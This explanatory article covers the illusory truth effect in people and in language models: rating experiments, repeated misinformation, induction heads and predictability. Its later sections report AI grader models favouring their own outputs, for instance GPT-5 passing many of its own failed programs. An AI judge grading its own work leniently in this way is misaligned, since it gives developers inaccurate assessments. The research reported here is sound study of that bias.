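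### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

The most common explanation is that people take a statement's being easy to process as a sign that it is true. The best support for this comes from experiments without repetition, such as the print-contrast experiment with "Osorno is in Chile", which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz published in 1999. Other researchers have found that people believe a speaker more when the speech is easy to understand. Christian Unkelbach added that people learn the link between ease and truth from experience and can learn the reverse, as the volunteers who practiced on easy-to-read falsehoods did. People must usually learn the link early, because five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults all showed the effect in *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development*.

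Unkelbach and Sarah Rom offer a different account, the referential theory. A statement calls up things in a person's memory, such as "lithium" and "Bolivia", and understanding the statement links them. Each repetition strengthens the links, and people judge a claim's truth by how many such links they have and how well the links fit together. On this theory, ease is a by-product of a coherent network in memory.

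The referential theory naturally explains why repetition adds little to the judged truth of absurd claims, because repeating "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" can't make it fit what a person knows about elephants. Taken strictly, however, the theory suggests that repetition should add nothing, and both Lacassagne and colleagues and Shechter and Klauer found small gains. Most other findings do not distinguish between the two accounts. In both, repetition makes a claim easier to process, and Mattavelli and colleagues note that the proposed mechanisms could well operate together.

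A third idea is that people may forget where a claim came from. Someone may reject a claim because they read it on a dubious website. Researchers explain in The Debrief's *Truth Effect* that the person may later forget the website while the claim remains easy to process. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, likewise separate the deliberate contribution of recollection from the automatic contribution of fluency.

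Forgetting can explain why the effect returns a week after people judge a claim, but if forgetting alone were responsible, the ordinary effect should grow with time, and Henderson and colleagues found that it shrinks. The two findings are compatible if familiarity and memory of the source both fade. People who had a reason to reject a claim can come to believe it more once they forget that reason, even as the claim becomes less familiar. Without such a reason, delay only weakens familiarity. Similarly, in the false-fame experiments, remembering the list protected people from mistaking a name on it for a famous one.

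### When trusting repetition makes sense

Outside the laboratory, having seen or heard a claim before may be decent evidence that it is true. People tend to seek out newspapers and acquaintances they consider reliable, and most of what those sources tell them is probably true. Bell and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, a claim someone has encountered is more likely to be true than one they have not.

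Bayes' rule shows how much familiarity can matter when judging whether a claim is true. If half of all claims are true, and a person has come across 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, a familiar claim has a 75% chance of being true and an unfamiliar one has a 33% chance. If this person can't remember anything else about a claim, they should use its familiarity to judge whether it is true.

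Choosing statements at random removes this advantage, as it did for the spelling list. Nine showings by the same computer program, unlike reports from nine independent witnesses, provide no more evidence than one. Hassan and Barber's participants still gave higher ratings to statements they had seen nine times than to those they had seen once.

People can adjust for repetition when the context makes it look suspicious. In one experiment that Hassan and Barber describe, a newspaper interview repeated, up to seven times, the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty. The repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which made the claim less believable. Mattavelli and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who were thinking about fake news judged repeated claims to be more fake than new ones.

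People may not notice less obvious changes in the context. Bell and colleagues labeled 60% of the claims as advertising for some participants and 20% for others. The first group had more reason to distrust what they had read, but repetition raised judged truth by about the same amount in both groups. This was a fairly mild test, since advertisements are often accurate and nobody told the participants how many of the claims were false.

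## Repeated statements and truth ratings in language models

Language models sometimes rate repeated statements as truer, as people do in the same kind of test. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found that an OpenAI model rated statements as truer if they had appeared earlier in its prompt. In September 2026, Bouleimen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four newer models. Repetition raised two models' truth ratings by about a point on a seven-point scale, barely changed a third's and had no detectable effect on the fourth's.

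### The first test

People remember the first part of an experiment during the second. The model in the 2023 experiment, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003, kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so if the researchers had shown it statements in one prompt and tested it in another, repetition could not have affected its answers. They also considered training the model further on the statements, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school.

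*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* solved this problem by including the first phase in the prompt for the second. The model first rated 32 statements. The second prompt restated each rating, for instance that the model had found "Most frogs are green" quite uninteresting, and then requested 32 more ratings, half for statements from the first phase and half for new ones.

The researchers ran this procedure 1,000 times and called each run a simulated participant. The runs used different statements in different orders, but all came from one model. They are more like one person filling in 1,000 versions of a questionnaire, each with no memory of the others, than like 1,000 people. For comparison, 1,000 UK adults completed the same questionnaires online.

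The researchers wrote 100 new statements for the experiment, such as "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs" and "Spiders have exactly six legs". Participants rated each one for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful it was), always from 1 to 6. The other three scales were there to detect a general rise in ratings. The researchers summarized the effect of repetition on each scale with a straight line:

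r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r′ is its average rating when it has appeared before, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the rise in rating for a statement with r = 3.5. The tilt is how the rise depends on r, and a negative tilt means that statements with lower initial ratings gain more. The table gives the offsets for statements that participants had first rated on a different scale.

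| Scale | Offset, people | Offset, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Only the truth offsets differ significantly from zero. The tilts for truth were −0.15 for people and −0.18 for the model. With these values, a statement that averages 2.0 when it is new rises to about 2.5 for people (2.0 + 0.26 − 0.15 × (2.0 − 3.5)) and about 2.8 for the model (2.0 + 0.54 − 0.18 × (2.0 − 3.5)). A statement that starts at 5.0 stays near 5.0 for people and rises to about 5.3 for the model.

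The line probably overestimates the rise for absurd claims. It predicts that a statement people rate 1.0 will rise by more than 0.6 points, which is about an eighth of the scale and far more than Lacassagne and colleagues found.

The model's offset is about twice the human one, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, and the human interval runs from 0.12 to 0.39, so the true effects could be the same size. There is better evidence that repetition raised the model's truth ratings specifically, rather than all its ratings, because the intervals for the other three scales end at 0.20 or below.

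When the first phase had already asked for a truth rating, the effect disappeared, with offsets of −0.07 for people and 0.00 for the model. This matches the earlier finding that judging a statement's truth at first sight protects people from the effect. But the model could have copied its earlier truth rating, which was in the second prompt. It gave that rating when the statement was new, so copying would produce an offset of zero however repetition affects a fresh judgment. The interval is also wide (−0.36 to 0.44), so a moderate effect remains possible.

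The model was a poor judge of truth to begin with. It rated "Spiders have exactly six legs" 6.0 on average, "definitely true", while people rated it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more between statements for the model than for people. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) mention this variability in the abstract of the published version, *Large Language Models respond to Influence like Humans*. In the longer version, they say they can't be fully confident of getting the same result with statements written by someone else.

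### Had human feedback shaped the model?

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* wrongly describes text-davinci-003 as a model trained only on text, with no additional training on human feedback. Scale, the data company that supplied the feedback, says in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* that OpenAI trained the model to produce text that would score well with a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's comparisons of outputs. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike as saying that the model was largely equivalent to the company's earlier models trained on human feedback.

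The ratings stand despite the mistake, but it does affect how to explain them. One explanation Griffin and colleagues suggest is that the model learned from its training text that people tend to treat often-repeated claims as true, and reproduced that pattern. If OpenAI had trained the model on text alone, any tendency to rate repeated claims as truer would have had to come from the text or from the way the network generalizes. Human feedback is another possible source, since graders may, for example, have preferred answers that accepted whatever the prompt contained.

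Reward models may also be biased toward the familiar. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models and found that more common English words tended to get higher scores. The trend was significant in all ten models for a question about the "best" and in seven for a question about the "worst", so the fact that pleasant words are more common doesn't fully explain it. But this familiarity comes from training, and nobody has shown that it makes a model believe a claim it has just read.

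Another proposed explanation, closer to the one given for humans, is that a familiarity signal in the model's internal activity might make it more likely to call a statement true. The experiment recorded only ratings, so it can't show whether that happened.

### A tweet that keeps coming back

Bouleimen and colleagues wanted to know whether language models behave enough like people to replace them in simulations of social media. They told each model that it was a Twitter user and showed it five feeds in turn, each with four tweets. One tweet appeared in all five feeds, and the other fifteen appeared once each. The model could repost a tweet, comment on it or do nothing, but it had to repost or comment on at least one tweet. In the same conversation, the researchers then asked it to rate the repeated tweet and three new statements from 1 to 7.

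The researchers used the 100 statements and four scales from the 2023 experiment. For each statement they made ten sets of feeds with different filler tweets, and they ran each set three times. They also ran three of the four models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. This gave 336,000 ratings, but that number overstates the evidence. The researchers report that repeating a run exactly gave practically the same ratings, so the second and third runs would have added very little.

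The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (Google) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

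All of these differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance.

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings about as much as it raised people's. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, five showings raised people's ratings by 15% of the scale's range, and Gemma's rose by 16%. The comparison is loose because those people waited a week and rated different statements from Gemma's.

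Gemma's average truth rating rose from 3.82 for new statements, just below "uncertain", to 4.79 for repeated ones, close to "possibly true". This was mostly a move in the wrong direction, since the researchers roughly classify 65 of the 100 statements as false, 25 as true and the rest as matters of opinion. GPT-5-nano's average rating was near "possibly false" for both new and repeated statements.

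The rating that a model gives a claim seems to depend about as much on the surrounding tweets as on the claim itself. Differences between the simulated feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variance in ratings, and differences between statements for 24.3%. Repetition, the rating scale and the choice of model together accounted for only 6.4%. The researchers can't say which features of the feeds affected the ratings. An average over thousands of ratings can still be precise, but it doesn't reliably predict the rating in any one conversation.

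### Truth in particular, or ratings in general?

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any others. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose the most. But they also fitted the equation from the 2023 experiment to their data, with 4 as the middle of the seven-point scale, and there the two models look much more alike. These are the figures at the higher temperature:

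| Model and scale | Average when new | Offset | Tilt | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, truth | 3.78 | 0.868 | −0.365 | 0.96 |
| Gemma, importance | 4.52 | 0.882 | −0.550 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, truth | 3.37 | 0.910 | −0.225 | 1.04 |
| Qwen, importance | 3.24 | 1.003 | −0.216 | 1.25 |

Gemma's offsets for truth and importance are almost equal, but its average rises are far apart, because the offset is the predicted rise for a statement that starts at 4 and Gemma's average starting ratings were different. Its truth ratings for new statements averaged 3.78, so the equation predicts an average rise of 0.868 − 0.365 × (3.78 − 4), or 0.95. Its importance ratings averaged 4.52, so the predicted rise is 0.882 − 0.550 × (4.52 − 4), or 0.60. Both predictions are close to the averages in the table.

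Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its importance ratings mainly because they started lower. For statements that start at 4 on both scales, repetition adds about 0.9 points to each rating. For statements that start at 2, it adds 1.6 points to truth and 2.0 to importance. Repetition raises truth more than importance only for statements that start above 4.

Both calculations are valid. The average describes how ratings changed for these 100 statements, and the regression compares the scales at the same starting point. But the starting ratings depend on which statements the researchers chose, and a different hundred could have reversed the order. It seems fairer to say that repetition raised Gemma's ratings in general, and raised truth and importance the most. The same description fits Qwen.

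A claim's importance depends partly on whether it is true. "Malicious aliens are intent on invasion" would matter much more if it were true, so a model that came to believe it might also rate it as more important. The rise in importance ratings could then be a result of the illusory truth effect instead of evidence against it. But in the 2023 experiment, repetition raised truth ratings and left importance ratings unchanged, both in people and in GPT-3. If belief affected importance strongly enough to explain the rise, importance ratings should have risen in that experiment too.

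The results for the ten opinions in the set, such as "Money can buy happiness", offer a little support for the original reading of Gemma. Repetition did not significantly change Gemma's truth ratings for these opinions, but it raised their sentiment ratings by 0.73. Qwen's truth ratings rose by 0.50 even for the opinions. Ten statements are too few to settle much, and the ratings for some, such as "Slavery is evil", may have had little room to rise.

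Llama's results are the least stable. Bouleimen and colleagues describe its slightly higher truth ratings after repetition as a small illusory truth effect, and the fall in its other ratings as an inverted mere-exposure effect. At the higher temperature, only the slight rise in truth and the fall in sentiment remained, while the falls in importance and interest were tiny and not significant.

### What the feed may have told the models

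The researchers chose which tweets to repeat without regard to truth, so the repetition was uninformative, but they did not tell the models this. A real Twitter user who kept seeing a claim might reasonably conclude that many people were sharing it, which would be a good reason to rate it as more important and perhaps a weak reason to believe it. Some of the rise in Gemma's and Qwen's ratings could therefore be ordinary inference from a misleading situation. The 2023 experiment used a prompt that looked like a questionnaire, which gives less reason for such an inference, and importance ratings did not rise.

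The models could also repost the tweets, which may have affected their ratings. In the published sample conversation, the repeated tweet is "A small number of women have tetrachromatic vision, so see more colours". The model ignores it in the first three feeds, reposts it in the last two, and then rates it "possibly true". Consistency with those two reposts might be enough to raise the rating, and the model had not reposted any of the new statements. Comparing runs in which a model reposted the claim with runs in which it ignored it would show how much this matters.

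Consistency probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In the same conversation, the model corrects a tweet that calls the Orange-tufted Spiderhunter a fish. If models mostly reposted claims they believed and corrected claims they doubted, consistency would have pushed high ratings up and low ratings down. But for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, repetition raised the ratings of the least believable statements most. At the higher temperature, the equation predicts that repetition raises Gemma's rating of a statement from 2.0 ("probably false") to 3.6. Consistency could still explain this if Gemma reposted doubtful claims freely. A rule requiring it to react to something in every feed might encourage that.

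It is also unclear whether the models' ratings represented their own judgments or those of the Twitter user they had been told to imitate. That instruction was still in the conversation when the ratings began, and the new instructions did not tell the models to drop the role. If a model predicts how a typical user would answer, higher truth ratings may only reflect people's tendency to believe claims they see repeatedly. That would suit the researchers, who want models that imitate people, but it seriously complicates using the results to determine whether familiarity misleads the model itself. The same problem applies to the simulated participants of 2023.

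The experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of a single appearance, because the models rated tweets they had seen five times and statements they had never seen, but none of the filler tweets they had seen once. In people, the first showing produces about half of the effect. All five copies stayed in the model's context window, so forgetting the source cannot explain the rise in its truth ratings.

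### Larger models and models that reason

None of the four models that Bouleimen and colleagues tested is a large frontier model, and no one appears to have repeated the truth-rating experiment on one. The researchers piloted a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, but dropped it because its answers kept running past the length limit. The omission matters because reasoning could help a model recall a relevant fact or detect that the claim has only been repeated.

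In the nearest test on larger models, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters which of two conflicting facts was right. They showed each model two tables about the same invented person, building or event, which differed in only one detail, such as a nationality. Since everything was fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers credited each table to a source, and most models chose a government agency's version over a social media user's.

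They then gave the social media user's version an advantage in three ways and measured how far the models' answer probabilities moved toward it:

| Change to the social media version | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.0 |
| Two users each post an identical table | 33.9 |
| One table credits both users | 6.2 |

When the social media user's table appeared twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's. The second copy named the same user and contained the same figures, so it gave no new evidence. A second user does provide some evidence, but naming one in the heading of a single table had little effect. The models responded mainly to how many times the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people vouched for it. This held for the largest models too, and telling them that repetition alone should not influence their choice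 usually did not restore their original preferences.

This is better evidence than the tweet experiment that repetition can sway a model when it should not, because the prompt stated the source of each copy. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the models had to pick one of two values immediately, without reasoning, and a model can favor a value that appears more often in the prompt without regarding it as more likely to be true. Schuster and colleagues liken the result to the illusory truth effect but did not collect truth ratings.

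An older experiment is relevant to interpreting GPT-5-nano's immunity. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again after a false statement. For example, the prompt might state that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* and then ask who directed it. They repeated the false statement up to ten times. In one version of the prompt, they stressed that they wanted the true answer.

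| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for the true answer | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 93.4% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 85.3% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 82.0% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 81.0% | 15.8% |

The figures are the share of answers that were correct. GPT-4o did far better than LLaMA-2-13B, but ten copies of a falsehood still lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points on questions it had previously got right. The second copy lowered it by more than twice as much as the first. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell further, from 98.2% to 57.8%. Bouleimen and colleagues cite this work as showing that both GPT models are resilient to repeated falsehoods, in line with their own result for GPT-5-nano, but "resilient" is too strong a word for drops this large.

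These falls are not a clean measure of familiarity either, because the false statement came just before the question and a model might reasonably assume the user wanted it to use the statement, especially after ten repetitions. Stressing the true answer reduced GPT-4o's fall at ten copies to about 18 points, so compliance probably caused at least part of the original fall. Still, the result makes it risky to generalize from GPT-5-nano to other OpenAI models.

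GPT-5-nano's result is fairly precise: its truth offset was −0.06, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.02, and its tilt was almost exactly zero. If repetition had failed to raise its ratings only when it could already judge the answer, ratings for statements in the middle of the scale would probably have risen somewhat, but the fitted line shows no rise. This is the best evidence so far that a model can be shown a claim five times without rating it as truer. It is unknown why GPT-5-nano differs from Gemma and Qwen, since the companies trained these models in different ways and on different data.

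*Study*, a University of Arizona news article by Mikayla Mace Kelley, provides some evidence from a reasoning model. It describes tests of seven models, including the full DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations that repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, where a model presumably has less knowledge to draw on. However, the conversations also used pressure and argument, so a model that gave in may have been deferring to the user.

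## Predictable text and the scores models give it

The rating experiments show how models rated repeated claims, but not how predictable those claims had become. For a model to make something like the human mistake, repetition has to make a claim more predictable, and that predictability has to make the model rate the claim as truer. Researchers have clearly shown that repetition makes text more predictable. The evidence that predictability raises the scores models give is mostly correlational, and it comes from models grading summaries and chat answers, not rating the truth of claims. No one appears to have measured both steps on the same claims.

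### What repetition does to the probabilities

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied why language models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it gave each token in each copy. For example, in "I love oranges. I love oranges.", they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first.

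They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then leveled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were already fairly probable at the start.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same pattern in eleven OPT and LLaMA models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. When they repeated "Answer is A" to the smallest LLaMA model, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The probability of repeated random tokens also rose to nearly 1, although it had risen much less in Xu's model. Yan and colleagues suggest that this difference may be due to the larger models and their far larger training sets.

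They also looked for the smallest repetition that has an effect. They kept some tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced the others at random in each copy, giving sequences like "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". Two shared tokens were enough for the model to start predicting the second from the first. The probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them, and how far apart they were made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models.

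This habit probably comes from the training text. People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, but they do reuse words. Yan and colleagues found in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model therefore predicts such text better if it raises the probability of words it has just seen. An article that has mentioned Osorno twice will probably mention it again, whether or not what it says about Osorno is true.

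### Induction heads

Part of the mechanism is known. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue patterns from earlier in the context. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, an induction head gives the most weight to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next.

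This normally takes at least two layers. A head in an earlier layer gives each token a record of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, can then find the token whose record matches the current token. If the model splits "Osorno" into "Os" and "orno", the record on the earlier "orno" is "Os". When "Os" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "orno" and makes "orno" the likely next token.

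Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, identify these heads with a string of random tokens, usually 50 of them, followed by an exact copy. Grammar and knowledge are no help with such a string, so a model can only predict the copy by using the original. For a string of n tokens, each head gets the score

score = (1/n) × Σ attention(xᵢ → xᵢ₋ₙ₊₁), for i from n + 1 to 2n

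With n = 50, the 60th token is a copy of the 10th, and the score measures how much weight the head gives to the 11th.

In the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, these scores jumped early in training, and the models became more accurate at predicting the copy soon afterward. The number of parameters did not significantly affect the timing. Whether the heads formed depended heavily on repetition in the training text. They did not form in models trained on stretches of text of 16 tokens or fewer, or in a model for which only 30% of the stretches contained a repeated pair of neighboring tokens.

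An induction head works even on random strings, so it does not depend on a sentence's meaning or truth. It can make a repeated falsehood as easy to predict as a repeated fact.

Repetition can also become predictable in other ways. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the beginnings of 16,000 sentences and had them always choose the most probable next token. The models fell into loops 82% of the time. Mahaut and Franzon then put two copies of each looping passage into a new prompt, and the models continued the same loop. The output was identical, but its probabilities started much lower when the prompt supplied the loop than when the models had fallen into it on their own. Some attention heads contributed in both situations, and others in only one.

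This makes it harder to treat low perplexity as a single signal of familiarity. A passage can have low perplexity because it has just appeared in the context or because the model would have written it anyway, and the model's internal activity may differ between the two cases.

### A worked example

The following invented probabilities illustrate how much perplexity can fall. A model reads "Osorno is in Chile" in the spelling list and again twenty messages later.

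| Token | Probability, first time | Surprisal | Probability, second time | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Os | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| orno | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| in | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chile | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 15.02 | | 4.12 |

The sentence's perplexity is exp(15.02 / 5), or about 20.2, the first time it appears and exp(4.12 / 5), or about 2.3, the second time. Nearly all the remaining surprisal comes from the first token, because little in the preceding text indicates that the sentence is about to be repeated.

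Suppose instead that the list had contained "Osorno is in Peru", and that "Peru" had a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.97 the second. The perplexity would fall from 28.9 to the same 2.3. The false version would be harder to predict than the true one at first, perhaps because the training text is more often right than wrong about Osorno, but both would be equally easy after repetition. A model that used predictability as a sign of truth would have some useful evidence on the first reading and would lose it after the repetition.

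However, copying alone does not raise the rating. When the user asks how likely it is that Osorno is in Chile, the words of the claim are easy to predict, but the model answers with a number, and the spelling list contained no such number to copy. For the rating to rise, some other mechanism has to link the claim's predictability to the number the model gives.

The exception is when the answer itself has appeared before. In one example from Yan and colleagues, the largest LLaMA model had to judge whether a sentence was positive. After seeing a repeated example with the answer "True", it also answered "True" for "Circulation revenue has decreased by 5% in Finland". The repeated link between "Answer:" and "True" seems to have outweighed the word "decreased". Repeating the word "true" in the context could therefore raise a model's truth ratings for reasons unrelated to how familiar the claims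 are.

### Higher scores for predictable text

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. Most of the evidence on whether predictability affects a model's judgments comes from this practice, because researchers can calculate the perplexity of each graded text and compare the model's grades with people's.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score summaries of news articles that human experts had already scored. They then grouped the summaries by score and calculated each group's average perplexity. These are the figures for coherence:

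| Coherence score | Average perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's scores | Average perplexity, grouped by experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7.03 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher scores to more predictable summaries, which is reasonable if clear writing is easier to predict. But the relationship was much stronger for GPT-4.

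GPT-4's scores were also related to the predictability of the original articles. The articles behind the summaries it scored 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, against 6.51 for those it scored 5. For the experts, the two figures were almost the same (7.67 and 7.63). A summary shouldn't get credit for the predictability of the article it summarizes, so this looks a little like spillover. Another possibility is that GPT-4 understood the more predictable articles better and gave higher scores when it could follow the material.

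The perplexities came from text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 model in the 2023 truth-rating experiment, because OpenAI did not release the necessary probabilities for GPT-4. Perplexities from this related model only approximate how predictable the text was for GPT-4.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used predictability to explain why models favor their own answers. They had eight models choose the better of two chat answers that people had already compared. When one answer was its own and the other was another model's, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time if they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time if they preferred the other.

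GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, but Wataoka and colleagues could not calculate its perplexities either, so they used six open models. Most tended to choose the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most models were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. Wataoka and colleagues infer that models favor their own answers because those answers are familiar, meaning they have low perplexity.

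A later comparison with more controls supports part of this explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers from other models in their family. With ties counted as half a win, answers won 55.1% of comparisons when the judge came from the same family and 48.3% when it came from another.

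Judge models predicted answers from their own model family much more easily than other answers, with an average perplexity of about 2 versus 4. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality, length and style, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. When they also controlled for predictability, the increase fell to about 12%.

That is a large reduction, but Awuni and colleagues caution that it does not show that predictability causes the preference. Their measure of style captured only broad similarity, not details such as the use of lists or hedging. If a Qwen judge gives higher scores to answers laid out the way Qwen models lay them out, the layout will raise both the score and the predictability. Controlling for predictability will then shrink the family effect even if predictability has no effect on the score.

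### Self-preference at equal perplexity

If predictability fully explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own output and another model's alike when both are equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no requirements. On two of their three benchmarks, a program can check the requirements, so it is clear when a judge is wrong. They measured self-preference with the ratio

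self-preference = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The most extreme case was GPT-5 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, for a ratio of about 20. Some of this is because stronger models make subtler mistakes, but GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most comparisons that matched outputs for how hard they were to judge.

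Pombal and colleagues had perplexities for nine open models. For each judge, they sorted all the outputs into quarters by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The IFEval figure is statistically compatible with no self-preference. The other quarters are of little use because they contain few of the judge's own outputs.

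Some self-preference therefore remains among highly predictable outputs, clearly on LiveCodeBench and barely on HealthBench. This is evidence that perplexity doesn't explain all of it. But this group is broad, covering a quarter of the outputs, and a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones in it.

Whether the judge recognized the output as its own made a bigger difference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition and predictability may overlap as explanations, since a model might recognize its own writing partly by how predictable it is.

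These ratios can't show whether predictability raises scores in general. If judges were more lenient toward all predictable text, they would pass more failed outputs, both their own and other models', and the increase would largely cancel out when Pombal and colleagues divided one by the other. Their result does limit how much of self-preference perplexity can explain.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how strongly predictability is related to scores. M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for grading, compared answers written in different languages. Its preferences had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, so it tended to prefer the more predictable answer. That correlation accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the model was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative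 was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

### Interrupting a chain of reasoning

These studies all compare texts that differ in many ways besides predictability. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) kept each answer the same and changed the material around it. The model Qwen3-8B answered factual questions, and other models judged its answers with or without seeing its reasoning. The judges had to say "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, so the pass rate (the share of answers judged "certain") is also a crude measure of confidence.

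Tu and colleagues then inserted four sentences of true but irrelevant general knowledge before or after the reasoning. The sentences included the facts that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days and that an adult skeleton has 206 bones. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge passed. Of all the answers, 44.8% were actually correct.

| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning | Facts inserted before | Facts inserted after |
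|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

When the facts came first, all six judges passed fewer answers, and for four of them the pass rate fell by more than 20 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed almost nothing, so it must have rejected nearly all of the correct answers too. The insertion therefore did not simply make the judges more careful.

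Tu and colleagues describe the insertion as disrupting fluency, but they did not measure perplexity, and the inserted sentences are fluent. These facts probably appear so often in training data that the sentences are easy to predict once they begin, and adding them might even lower the average perplexity of the whole chain. The insertions clearly disrupt coherence, however, because the number of bones in a skeleton has nothing to do with the question.

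The results for facts inserted after the reasoning also suggest that perplexity is not the whole explanation. A model calculates each token's probability from the tokens before it, so sentences added after the reasoning don't change the reasoning's surprisal. DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate still fell from 24.4% to 1.8%, and GPT-4o's fell by more than nine points. The added sentences could, however, have made the answer less predictable, since it came after them.

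A simpler explanation is that the judges took the irrelevant facts as a sign that something had gone wrong. A model that starts discussing the boiling point of water when someone asks about Toyota may well be malfunctioning, which is some reason to doubt its answer. If so, the judges were using weak evidence, and several gave it far too much weight.

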